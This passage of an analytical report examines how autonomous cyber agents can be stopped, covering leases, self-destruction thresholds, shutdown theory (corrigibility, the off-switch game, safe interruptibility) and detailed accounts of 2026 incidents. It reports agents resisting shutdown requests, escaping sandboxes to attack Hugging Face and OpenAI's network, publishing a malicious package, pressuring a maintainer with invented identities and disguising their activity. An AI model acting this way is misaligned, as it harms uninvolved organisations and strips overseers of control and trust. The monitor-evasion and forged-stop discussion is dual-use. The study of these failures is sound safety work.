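| 100 times | 1.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% |

With $L = 1{,}000C$, the agent should destroy itself even if it is 99.8 per cent likely to be healthy, so weak evidence of compromise is enough. Suppose the monitor checks the agent every hour, and there is one chance in 10,000 that someone has compromised it since the last check. Any sign that is more than about ten times as likely in a compromised agent as in a healthy one justifies destruction. If the monitor catches 95 per cent of compromises and has a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a single alarm easily meets this standard, because it raises the probability of compromise to nearly 9 per cent.

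At that false alarm rate, however, only about 12 per cent of healthy agents would get through 90 days of hourly checks. An operation lasting months would nearly always end in self-destruction, even if nobody attacked the agent. Stopping on every alarm is still the better choice unless compromise is rarer than about one in 950,000 checks, so the researchers' advice holds for a dangerous agent on a hostile network. An operator who finds the failure rate unacceptable should use a better monitor or run a shorter operation, since raising the threshold would mean accepting more risk than the operation is worth.

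The same reasoning can set an expiry date. A monitor that misses 5 per cent of compromises, and never catches them later, leaves a 0.0005 per cent risk of undetected compromise each hour. This adds up to 0.1 per cent after 200 hours, or just over eight days. At that point the agent should stop, even if the monitor has never raised an alarm. The operator could then replace it with a clean copy and restart the count.

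The advice is much weaker for an agent that protects people. If shutting down a hospital's defence agent during an attack would do as much harm as leaving a compromised one running, the threshold for shutting it down is a 50 per cent chance that it is compromised. Kott likewise wants designers to weigh the harm an agent might do against the losses if it does not act. He mentions self-destruction only for exceptional cases "when no other possibility is available", alongside contacting a human controller or entering a fail-safe mode.

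All these figures rest on the assumption that false alarms are accidental, but an adversary can cause them. Someone who deliberately triggers a covert agent's monitor has probably found the agent, which is a good reason to destroy it anyway. But an intruder who learns what triggers the monitor of an agent defending a hospital can make that agent destroy itself just before the attack. Defensive agents should therefore self-destruct only on evidence that an outsider cannot easily produce, such as a failed signature check on the agent's own code. Unusual traffic should lead only to milder measures.

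Another agent can also decide when to terminate a compromised one. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (2019) describes a fictional battle in which a defence agent judges from a suspicious reply that a neighbouring agent is compromised. Twenty-eight seconds into the scenario, it quarantines or destroys the neighbour's code and puts a copy of itself on the neighbour's device. This avoids relying on a compromised agent to judge itself, but it gives every agent the power to destroy others. An adversary who captured one agent could use it to destroy and replace the healthy ones. Kott and colleagues want agents to verify each other through attestation and observed behaviour, and warn that adversaries may add agents with false identities. Requiring two neighbours to agree would prevent a captured agent from destroying others on its own.

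### False clocks and missing timers

Expiry dates and leases depend on the time, and whoever controls a machine can usually set its clock. Turning the clock back a month gives an expired agent another month. The harness can record the latest clock reading and refuse to run if the clock later shows an earlier time, but this does not detect a stopped or slowed clock. It can also limit the number of actions the agent takes, which does not depend on the clock. At one action every five seconds, an agent would reach a limit of 100,000 in just under six days.

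Moving the machine's clock forward is an easy way to cause a false trip. A harness can detect whether the clock has been moved forward or back by comparing it with signed time from an outside server, but only while it can reach that server.

Forged renewals are a smaller problem because renewals are signed, as stop commands are. But someone who steals the signing key could keep renewing a runaway agent indefinitely, so the key that renews leases should have at least as much protection as the one that stops agents. An operator can limit the damage by setting a final expiry date that no renewal can extend.

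An expiry timer doesn't work if somebody removes it. The timer is normally part of the harness, and anyone who copies the weights can run them in a harness without one. An agent that writes software could also produce such a copy itself, either deliberately or by accidentally leaving out a file. Even a low failure rate can leave several agents running in a large population. If 10,000 copies reach their expiry date and one timer in 1,000 fails, ten copies keep running.

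The most dependable timers are therefore outside the agent's machine. If the model runs on the operator's servers, they can stop answering when the lease ends, and changing the clock or the harness on the agent's machine won't prevent this. Short-lived credentials have a similar effect. If an agent carries its own weights and needs no login, its timer is only as secure as the machine it runs on.

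### What deletion removes and what it leaves

Besides stopping an agent, self-deletion on a fixed date leaves others less time to find and study it. Bellovin, Landau and Lin observe that a bomb destroys itself when it explodes, but a cyber weapon can survive for others to recover, study and reuse. A few researchers at private companies reverse-engineered Stuxnet in their spare time. A weapon planted for later use is at particular risk because its owner is unlikely to know if the other side finds it.

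Deletion is an unreliable protection, however. It cannot reach copies that somebody has already made. It also takes nearly seven minutes to overwrite 800 gigabytes of weights at 2 gigabytes a second, and a captor who disconnects the power before then keeps whatever has not been overwritten. Bellovin, Landau and Lin suggest that once a weapon has served its purpose, the attacker could disclose the software flaws it used, so that potential victims can repair them before anyone reuses the weapon. States may be reluctant to disclose a flaw that they might want to use again, and some victims would be slow to install the repair.

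Destroying an agent also destroys its records. If a monitor destroys an agent by mistake, the operator needs those records to find out why, or the replacement will probably fail in the same way. A hostile insider could also trigger self-destruction to hide what the agent had been doing.

On friendly networks, a log kept outside the agent avoids most of this problem. A covert agent has no safe place to send a log, so its operator must either leave evidence for an opponent or lose it altogether. Most covert operators would rather lose it, which makes it harder for anyone else to hold them to account.

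### Why operators loosen the limits

Operators bear most of the cost of a false trip, while strangers may bear most of the cost of an agent that runs on, so operators may set the threshold for stopping an agent too high. If a runaway agent would cause losses 1,000 times the cost of a false trip, it should stop when the probability that it is compromised reaches 0.1 per cent. An operator who expects to pay only 1 per cent of those losses would wait until the probability reached 9.1 per cent. That operator would let an agent run with a 5 per cent chance of compromise, which is 50 times the level at which it should stop.

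Experience also encourages managers to lengthen leases. A 24-hour lease produces a false trip about once a year, and somebody has to explain each one, while the runaway agents that the lease exists to stop may not appear for a decade. After the second false trip, a manager who extends the lease to a week will seem to have fixed a problem. Keeping the limits in a signed configuration that needs a second person's approval would at least make such changes deliberate.

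Some states may want an agent that attacks when it loses contact instead of shutting down. Dubber and Lazar describe a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed a country's leadership or cut it off from cyberspace. They expect the idea to appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Such a system would treat lost contact as a signal to attack, so a severed cable could start a conflict. A state that wanted a cyber dead hand would have no reason to include a lease, because the lease would stop the agent when it was meant to retaliate.

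## Whether an agent will accept being stopped

A lease or an expiry date can stop an agent without its agreement if the agent cannot alter the timer. Many everyday stops depend on agreement, however, because the operator tells the agent to stop and relies on it to comply. Years before capable agents existed, theorists were asking whether such an agent would comply, and their answers affect how far an operator can rely on obedience.

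### Cooperative and enforced stops

A cooperative stop is an instruction that the agent has to read, understand and carry out. In an enforced stop, the harness, the operating system or the hardware ends the agent's activity regardless of what the model writes next. When an agent was deleting Summer Yue's emails, her orders to it were a cooperative stop, and shutting down its process was an enforced one.

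An enforced stop still depends a little on the agent's earlier behavior, because the agent may have tampered with its harness or copied itself elsewhere. An agent disposed to avoid being stopped is therefore a problem even for an operator who plans to force it to stop rather than ask.

Cooperation also lets the agent tidy up its work before it stops, instead of leaving this to a clean-up program.

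### Why an agent with a goal may avoid being stopped

An agent may avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a line by co-author and computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Staying in operation helps with almost any task, so an agent that chooses actions by their results may rate avoiding shutdown highly.

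Suppose the operator will stop the agent with probability $g$ if it does nothing about it, and with a lower probability $f$ if it interferes. Let $V_{\text{run}}$ and $V_{\text{stop}}$ be how well its goal fares in each case, and $k$ the cost of interfering. Interference pays when

$$(g - f)(V_{\text{run}} - V_{\text{stop}}) > k$$

If finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent, being stopped is worth nothing, and interfering cuts the chance of a stop from 50 to 10 per cent, the agent gains by interfering whenever $k$ is below 4. Developers can try to change each part of this inequality. Putting the switch out of the agent's reach makes $f$ equal to $g$, penalties raise $k$, and most of the theoretical work is on closing the gap between $V_{\text{run}}$ and $V_{\text{stop}}$.

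The argument matters more for a cyber agent built to evade detection and shutdown than for an office assistant, which has no comparable reason to learn that a shutdown is an obstacle. The cyber agent's training rewards the skills it would need to interfere with a shutdown, so both $f$ and $k$ are likely to be low. It also has to resist attempts by a target network's defenders to stop it, and nobody can be sure that a model trained to do this will reliably treat its operator's stop differently.

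Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an agent will not necessarily try to stay on just because staying on is useful to it. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and a stop that hinders one goal may serve another. This is a fair criticism of the claim that nearly all agents resist shutdown, but it is less reassuring about an agent whose developers have rewarded it mainly for completing operations.

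### Corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, use that word for an agent that tolerates or assists correction by its programmers. A corrigible agent does not deceive or manipulate them, repairs or at least reports broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. They then study the simplest kind of correction, a shutdown button. They look for a utility function (a rule that gives every outcome a number, which the agent tries to make as high as possible) under which the agent would:

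- shut down when somebody presses the button;
- not try to prevent the press;
- not try to cause it;
- ensure that any agents it builds also obey the button;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to reward the agent for the normal goal while the shutdown button is unpressed and for shutting down once somebody presses it. The size of the shutdown reward is hard to set. Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 units of reward, the chance of a press is 50 per cent, and the agent can change that chance to 10 or 90 per cent by giving up 1 unit.

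| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | **8.2** | 1.8 |
| 10 | **10** | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | **18** |

The agent leaves the button alone only when the two rewards are nearly equal. An agent that prefers to be shut down is also dangerous, because it might do harm to provoke its operators into pressing the button.

A balance set in advance does not last, since the agent's prospects change as it works. The paper therefore examines a technique called utility indifference, which recalculates the reward for shutting down after each action $a$ by adding a correction:

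$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed}; a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed}; a]$$

Here $U_N$ is the utility function for the normal goal, $U_S$ is the one for shutting down, and $E$ is the expected value. With this correction, the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any utility to change the odds of the button being pressed. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button.

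Soares and colleagues show that this solution fails in two ways. One is that it gives the agent no reason to make the things it builds stoppable. If leaving the stop mechanism out of a new program saves a second, the agent leaves it out, because the correction fully compensates it for the harm this does to a later shutdown. This would be a serious fault in a cyber agent that installs programs on other machines or copies itself.

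The other failure arises because the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, an average of 5. If it arranges for the button to be pressed whenever the coin lands tails, its expected score rises to 10, because it considers only cases where the button isn't pressed, and in all of those the coin lands heads. It therefore has a reason to cause its own shutdown after bad news and to block a shutdown that would follow good news.

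Soares and colleagues concluded that no known proposal met all five conditions. They also opposed relying on restraints and thought it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot." For example, penalizing deception encourages the agent to look for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception doesn't cover. This is a good reason not to depend on restraint alone. But operators cannot verify the motives of the agents they deploy, and removing the enforced stop would not improve those motives.

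### Safe interruptibility

An agent can also learn from experience to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a larger reward by carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to switch the robot off and carry it indoors. In a simplified version, sorting earns 0.6 and a completed trip outside earns 1. The interruptions reduce the average reward for a trip to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside, although nobody wanted to discourage the trips.

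Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour rather than as part of its surroundings. While the interruption lasts, the robot follows different rules, such as "stop moving". Whether it learns to avoid interruptions then depends on the learning algorithm.

Many algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the reward $r$ just received and the value of the next situation $s'$. Two well-known algorithms calculate the target differently:

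$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

The factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning updates its estimate using the best action available next, even if an interruption forces the agent to do something else. In the warehouse, it continues to value the trip at about 1, so the interruptions do not deter the agent. Sarsa uses the action that the agent actually took, including a forced stop, so its estimate drifts towards 0.5 and the agent learns to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions and that Sarsa is not. They also show that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if, during an interruption, it uses the action the agent would have chosen itself.

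The proof requires the agent to keep exploring, so interruptions cannot always take effect while it is learning. Under one schedule, a stop may work only 99 per cent of the time in a situation the agent has met 10,000 times, though this approaches 100 per cent with experience. That failure rate is acceptable in a simulation but not on a live network.

The theory has a larger gap for today's agents. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. Developers mostly use such methods to train language models with reinforcement learning. The theory also covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted, but a language model can infer from its instructions and general knowledge that a shutdown would leave its task unfinished, even if nobody has ever interrupted it.

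The paper also sets aside interruptions the agent knows about in advance, such as a nightly shutdown. The operator wants the agent to prepare for these, so an agent that behaves as if no stop will come is the wrong design. An expiry date on a cyber agent raises the same problem.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the agent a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot considering an action can take it at once, bypassing the person in charge; switch itself off; or propose the action and wait while the person either allows it or switches the robot off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

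Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times (-20) = 4$$

A perfect human allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 0 = 8$$

The robot does better by deferring because the human's decision contains information the robot lacks. If the human switches it off, the robot avoids a loss of 20.

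People make mistakes, however. If the human errs with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

$$0.8 \times 10 \times (1-e) + 0.2 \times (-20) \times e = 8 - 12e$$

This exceeds 4 only when $e$ is below one third. Deferring to a person who decides by tossing a coin is worth 2, so the robot would do better to bypass them. The paper's own model of human error is milder, because people make fewer errors as the stakes rise.

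The robot's incentive to defer also depends on its uncertainty. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to the action being good. Acting is worth $30p - 20$ and deferring to a perfect human is worth $10p$, so the gain from deferring is $20(1-p)$.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect human | Gain from deferring | Human error rate at which deferring stops paying |
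|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | Any error at all |

A robot that is 100 per cent confident has no incentive to accept being stopped. It is indifferent if the human is perfect, and prefers to bypass a human who might make even one mistake. This holds whether or not its confidence is justified, so an overconfident agent is more likely to be wrong and harder to correct. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a version where the human sends the robot information about their preferences. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

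An agent with no idea what people want is useless, so making it as uncertain as possible is not a solution. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that strengthening the agent's incentive to defer eventually reduces the value it produces, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. They also assume that the person's decision is the agent's only source of information. If the agent could get the same information elsewhere, it might disable the off switch, get the information and then decide for itself.

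Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on uncertainty. They imagine an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is unsure what produces it. The agent would want to learn which drugs work best, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Uncertainty makes an agent correctable only about the things it is uncertain of, and the programmers may have made their mistake in something the agent is certain of.

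The game's reassuring result is unlikely to hold for a covert cyber agent. Its operator seldom knows what is happening on the target network and so may make wrong decisions fairly often. Opponents may also forge stop commands. If a forged stop arrives with probability $q$ regardless of whether the action is good, and the operator is otherwise perfect, deferring is worth $8(1-q)$, and the agent no longer gains by it once $q$ reaches one half. Signed commands therefore give a well-designed agent better reason to obey, as well as keeping opponents out.

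### Thornley's theorem and the replies to it

The philosopher Elliott Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His 2024 theorem, as Thorstad sets it out, concerns an agent that can raise or lower the chance of a press and whose preferences satisfy six conditions. Most of the conditions are standard in the theory of rational choice. For example, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed.

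The most disputed condition is that the agent cares only about the results of manipulating the button, not about the manipulation itself. Thorstad compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something off the pavement than leave it, but prefers to drop it once its owner tells it to. Similarly, an agent that respects people's wishes may prefer to keep running in general but prefer to stop when asked. The request is also evidence that continuing would do harm, as in the off-switch game.

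Thornley's defence is that it would be difficult to train an agent to dislike tampering with its button. Thorstad replies that developers would need to train this specific aversion only if the agent were otherwise inclined to ignore people, which the theorem does not establish. His reply is fairly strong against his main target, the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when carrying on would cause an existential catastrophe, but it is weaker for lesser harms. An agent could care enough about people to avoid ending civilisation and still ignore a command to stop breaking into the wrong company's server.

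Other formal arguments start from the range of goals an agent might have. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training data, and construct new situations in which most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad considers the assumption implausible because models generalise from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a related objection to earlier work by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that an agent's behaviour under most variations of its goals reveals little about how it will behave under its actual goals.

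Thornley's own solution is to train agents that have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, and prefer one outcome to another only when both take the same time. Such an agent has no reason to give anything up for a longer run. In experiments that Thorstad describes, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid with a button for delaying shutdown. The training rewarded the agents for choosing at random between short and long runs and for collecting as many coins as possible in whichever run they got. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

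Thorstad objects that making an agent neutral about how long it runs sacrifices performance. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields ten, an ordinary agent takes the long run. A neutral agent takes each half the time and averages 5.5 coins, yet it gets the highest score for usefulness because the measure compares each run only with the best possible run of the same length. The loss could be especially large for a covert cyber agent. Without a preference for a longer operation, it may also have little reason to avoid being caught, which is one of the main things its operator built it to do.

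### What training for compliance can and cannot replace

Developers can also train models to stop when told. Thorstad reports tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which three of 13 models carried on past an announced shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. But researchers at Google DeepMind found that clearer instructions eliminated the behaviour in the models they tried.

Agents now usually comply with a simple request to stop, but not always. In *ShutdownMod*, which Thornley co-wrote, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of agents' work and gave seven models a way to check the operator's signature. The models failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of cases on three sets of software tasks.

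An agent needs both training to accept being stopped and a way to authenticate stop requests. When the researchers removed the signature check, one model's non-compliance on the hardest set rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent. Without the check, obedient models also stopped for unauthorised requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so for 26 of the 32 that the researchers had placed in data it was reading. An opponent could exploit this to switch off an agent defending a network. Authentication alone is not enough, because in recorded sessions with real developers, 61 per cent of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some of these agents said they wanted to finish their work first.

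Good results on such a test are only limited evidence that an agent will accept being stopped. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent would get a perfect score if it manipulated its operator into never asking for a stop. They also tested only goals that people had given the models, so their results are weak evidence about an agent with a hidden goal from its training. An attacker who subverts a model can remove its compliance along with its other desirable behavior, or plant a trigger that switches the compliance off.

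Training helps most with the parts of a stop that enforcement handles badly. It makes an orderly shutdown more likely, reduces the chance of an agent interfering with its harness beforehand, and may be all an operator has when the agent is running on someone else's machine. Unless the agent is already doing serious damage, an operator with an enforced stop can first ask the agent to stop, then cut it off if it hasn't done so by a deadline.

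Requested and enforced stops can fail together. An agent that refuses a request to stop because it is pursuing another aim is also the most likely to have tampered with the enforced stop. For such agents, the operator needs a stop that the agent cannot tamper with, and drills that show it works.

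## What the incidents of 2026 showed about detection and stopping

In 2026, several organisations had to stop agents that had gone beyond what anyone had authorised. Most of these agents were taking security tests, in which a model tries to break into a practice target. The organisations' accounts of these incidents include enough dates to work out how long the agents went unnoticed and how long people took to stop them.

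### How long the agents went unnoticed

| Case | Began | Noticed | Delay | Who noticed, and from what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | By 13 July | At most 58 hours | Hugging Face, from its own security alerts |
| The same agents, from OpenAI's side | 8 July (internet access) | 19 July | 11.5 days | OpenAI, from unusual activity in its own network |
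| The UK AI Security Institute's test agents | 25 July | 28 July | About 3 days | The institute, from unusual outgoing traffic |
| OpenAI's agents at Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 44 to 74 days | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | April (earliest case) | 23 July | 84 to 113 days | Anthropic, from a review of old test records |

The ranges arise where one of the dates is a month rather than a day.

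OpenAI learned in August what had happened on 18 June at the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event and between 10 and 40 days after finding out. Victims need that time to look for damage and change passwords, so an operator's delay in telling them should count towards the length of an incident.

### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

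The best-documented case began while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Each agent had its own sandbox, and none was supposed to reach the internet or the other agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted on behalf of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board over five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

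OpenAI had three warnings before the attack, according to its August 2026 technical report. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were leaving each other messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked a shared service offline. The next day, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement without the known flaws.

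OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had reached the internet again. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board, although their colleagues had come across it twice.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. The failure to act seems more important. In June, people traced the alarm to its source and let the run continue. In July, they stopped the agents but restarted the tests before they understood what the agents had been doing. A more sensitive detector would not have helped with either mistake. A stop on 27 June might not have prevented the attack either, because OpenAI might have restarted the tests within days, as it did in July.

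The agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, about 76 hours after the July restart. The alarm that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began ending the runs at 17:37, about 281 hours after the restart. OpenAI therefore took nearly four times as long to notice the problem, decide to act and begin stopping the runs as the agents took to do serious harm.

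### The victim noticed first

Several layers of Hugging Face's own security software raised alerts during the attack, but the alerts' priority was too low and nobody connected them while the agents were still active, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's report of 27 July. Monitoring whole sequences is meant to catch this kind of pattern. Most of the attack also took place over a weekend, which did not help.

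Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that software using language models to sort alerts eventually connected the signals. The security team cut the agents' network access on 13 July, and the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day. The agents may have been harder to spot because they broke so little. According to Fortune (2026), Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's July report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and described it as mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

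Hugging Face did not know whose agents had broken in or which model they used, so it had nobody to contact. Instead, it reported the attack to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer checking whether its own data was safe.

OpenAI's alarm on 19 July concerned attacks on its own network that had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. While investigating these attacks, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they contacted Hugging Face on 20 July about revoking the credentials, they learned that it had already revoked two of them after the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports, based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference, that this was how the company found out it was responsible. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's network,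 the discovery might have taken much longer.

Such a gap can be dangerous when the victim has to guess who is attacking. The security expert Bruce Schneier thought the same attack would have become an international crisis if it had come from a Chinese company's model (*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026).

When responders at Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days. noze reports that an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and the team had to decode the agents' disguised traffic to recover the rest. Organisations that may face such an attack would benefit from choosing and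 testing a model for this work in advance.

### From alarm to shutdown at OpenAI

On Sunday 19 July, OpenAI took 5 hours 34 minutes from the alarm to begin ending the runs. In that time, agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets and took control of a machine outside their container. One agent completed its test challenge at 17:34 UTC, three minutes before staff began ending the runs. The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent with those credentials might have been able to interfere with the system that had raised the alarm. This is a good reason to keep a monitor's credentials out of any store that the monitored network can reach.

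Ending the runs did not remove everything the agents had created or stop every related model. At 00:55 UTC the next day, responders deleted an administrator account that an agent had created about eight hours earlier. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the same family of research models, but on 29 July OpenAI identified and shut down another version that had been running with little traffic. Operators need a complete list of what is running to shut all of it down.

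Some of the agents active on 19 July were part of a separate test and used a different model from the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. They found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. The earlier agents' runs had ended, but the access they had opened still worked, so the system had never returned to a safe state.

### Anthropic's search through old tests

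Anthropic began looking for similar cases only after OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review, begun on 23 July, of 141,006 past test runs. The company stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. By the next day, it had found six runs in which models had broken into real systems, affecting three organisations.

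The tests took place in environments run by Irregular, an outside testing firm, where cases involving Google's and Meta's models also arose. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but the test machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4 per cent chance of including any of the six, so ordinary spot checks would probably have missed them. A search for contact with the internet found them in a day. Since the machines were not supposed to have a connection, a simple rule could have raised an alarm at the first outside contact. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

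The models responded differently as evidence mounted that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs, its written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public registry. It had reasoned that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials taken from one of them to enter more of a security company's infrastructure.
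- An internal research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped without a prompt.

Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The models also faced different tasks. Even the most encouraging case is limited evidence for relying on an agent to stop itself, because the model stopped only after it had broken in. The other two models explicitly raised the possibility of real harm in their reasoning during the runs, so a monitor reading it would have had evidence to act on.

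Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything and might never have known without Anthropic's review.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had the shortest time from alarm to shutdown. It had run a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer.

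AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so an outside connection was not suspicious in itself. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alarm, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

Although the response was fast, the alarm came late. It came from general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the test in real time. An agent that did the same things through an ordinary connection might have continued longer.

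Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. The runs were not independent, so this proportion, about one in five, is not a reliable failure rate. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. Ending the first agent's run would not have removed any of this.

People outside the institute prevented some of the possible damage. A maintainer of the open-source project rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm but judged that it had been narrowly avoided in several cases. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so investigators could not have relied on the public pages alone.

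### What stopped the agents

| Case | What stopped the activity | How quickly | What nobody could undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its security team cut network access | Within 58 hours of the break-in | Agents had copied private source code and secrets |
| OpenAI's own network | Staff ended the test runs | They began 5 hours 34 minutes after the alarm | Agents had read 956 secrets |
| AISI | Staff ended the runs and isolated the machines | Within an hour of the alarm | Agents had sent deceptive messages to real people |
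| Anthropic, malicious package | PyPI's security systems removed it | After about an hour online | It had run on 15 systems |
| Anthropic, internal model | The model stopped itself | After it had broken in | It had already entered a real company's systems |

Revoking a stolen credential cannot recover the data copied with it. In all of these cases, part of the harm was already permanent when the activity stopped.

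PyPI's removal of the package was the only clearly automatic stop, and PyPI was not the operator. At OpenAI, AISI and Hugging Face, people had to read an alarm, decide what it meant and act. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs in the Hugging Face attack ended early on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face cut the connection, but could not establish why. If the runs had reached a limit, that limit did more to reduce the attack than any decision OpenAI made that week.

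The alarms that led OpenAI and AISI to stop running agents came from ordinary security tools, which detected odd logins or network traffic. Neither came from a monitor that followed the agents' tasks. Monitoring the agents' written reasoning might have worked better. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An earlier alarm would also have helped only if staff had treated it as a reason to stop. After the alarm of 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, they let the run continue.

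How long an agent had been stuck could be another signal. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of them may be impossible. These made up 22 per cent of the benchmark but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that had been solved. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked. AISI similarly found that some of its agents had faulty instructions and wrongly believed that they could not solve the challenge within its intended limits, though others misbehaved even with the right instructions.

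An operator could use this pattern by ending a run, or sending it to a person, after a set period without progress. The operator would lose some successes, since hard tasks take time, but would not need to judge the agent's intentions.

### Pauses and repairs after the incidents

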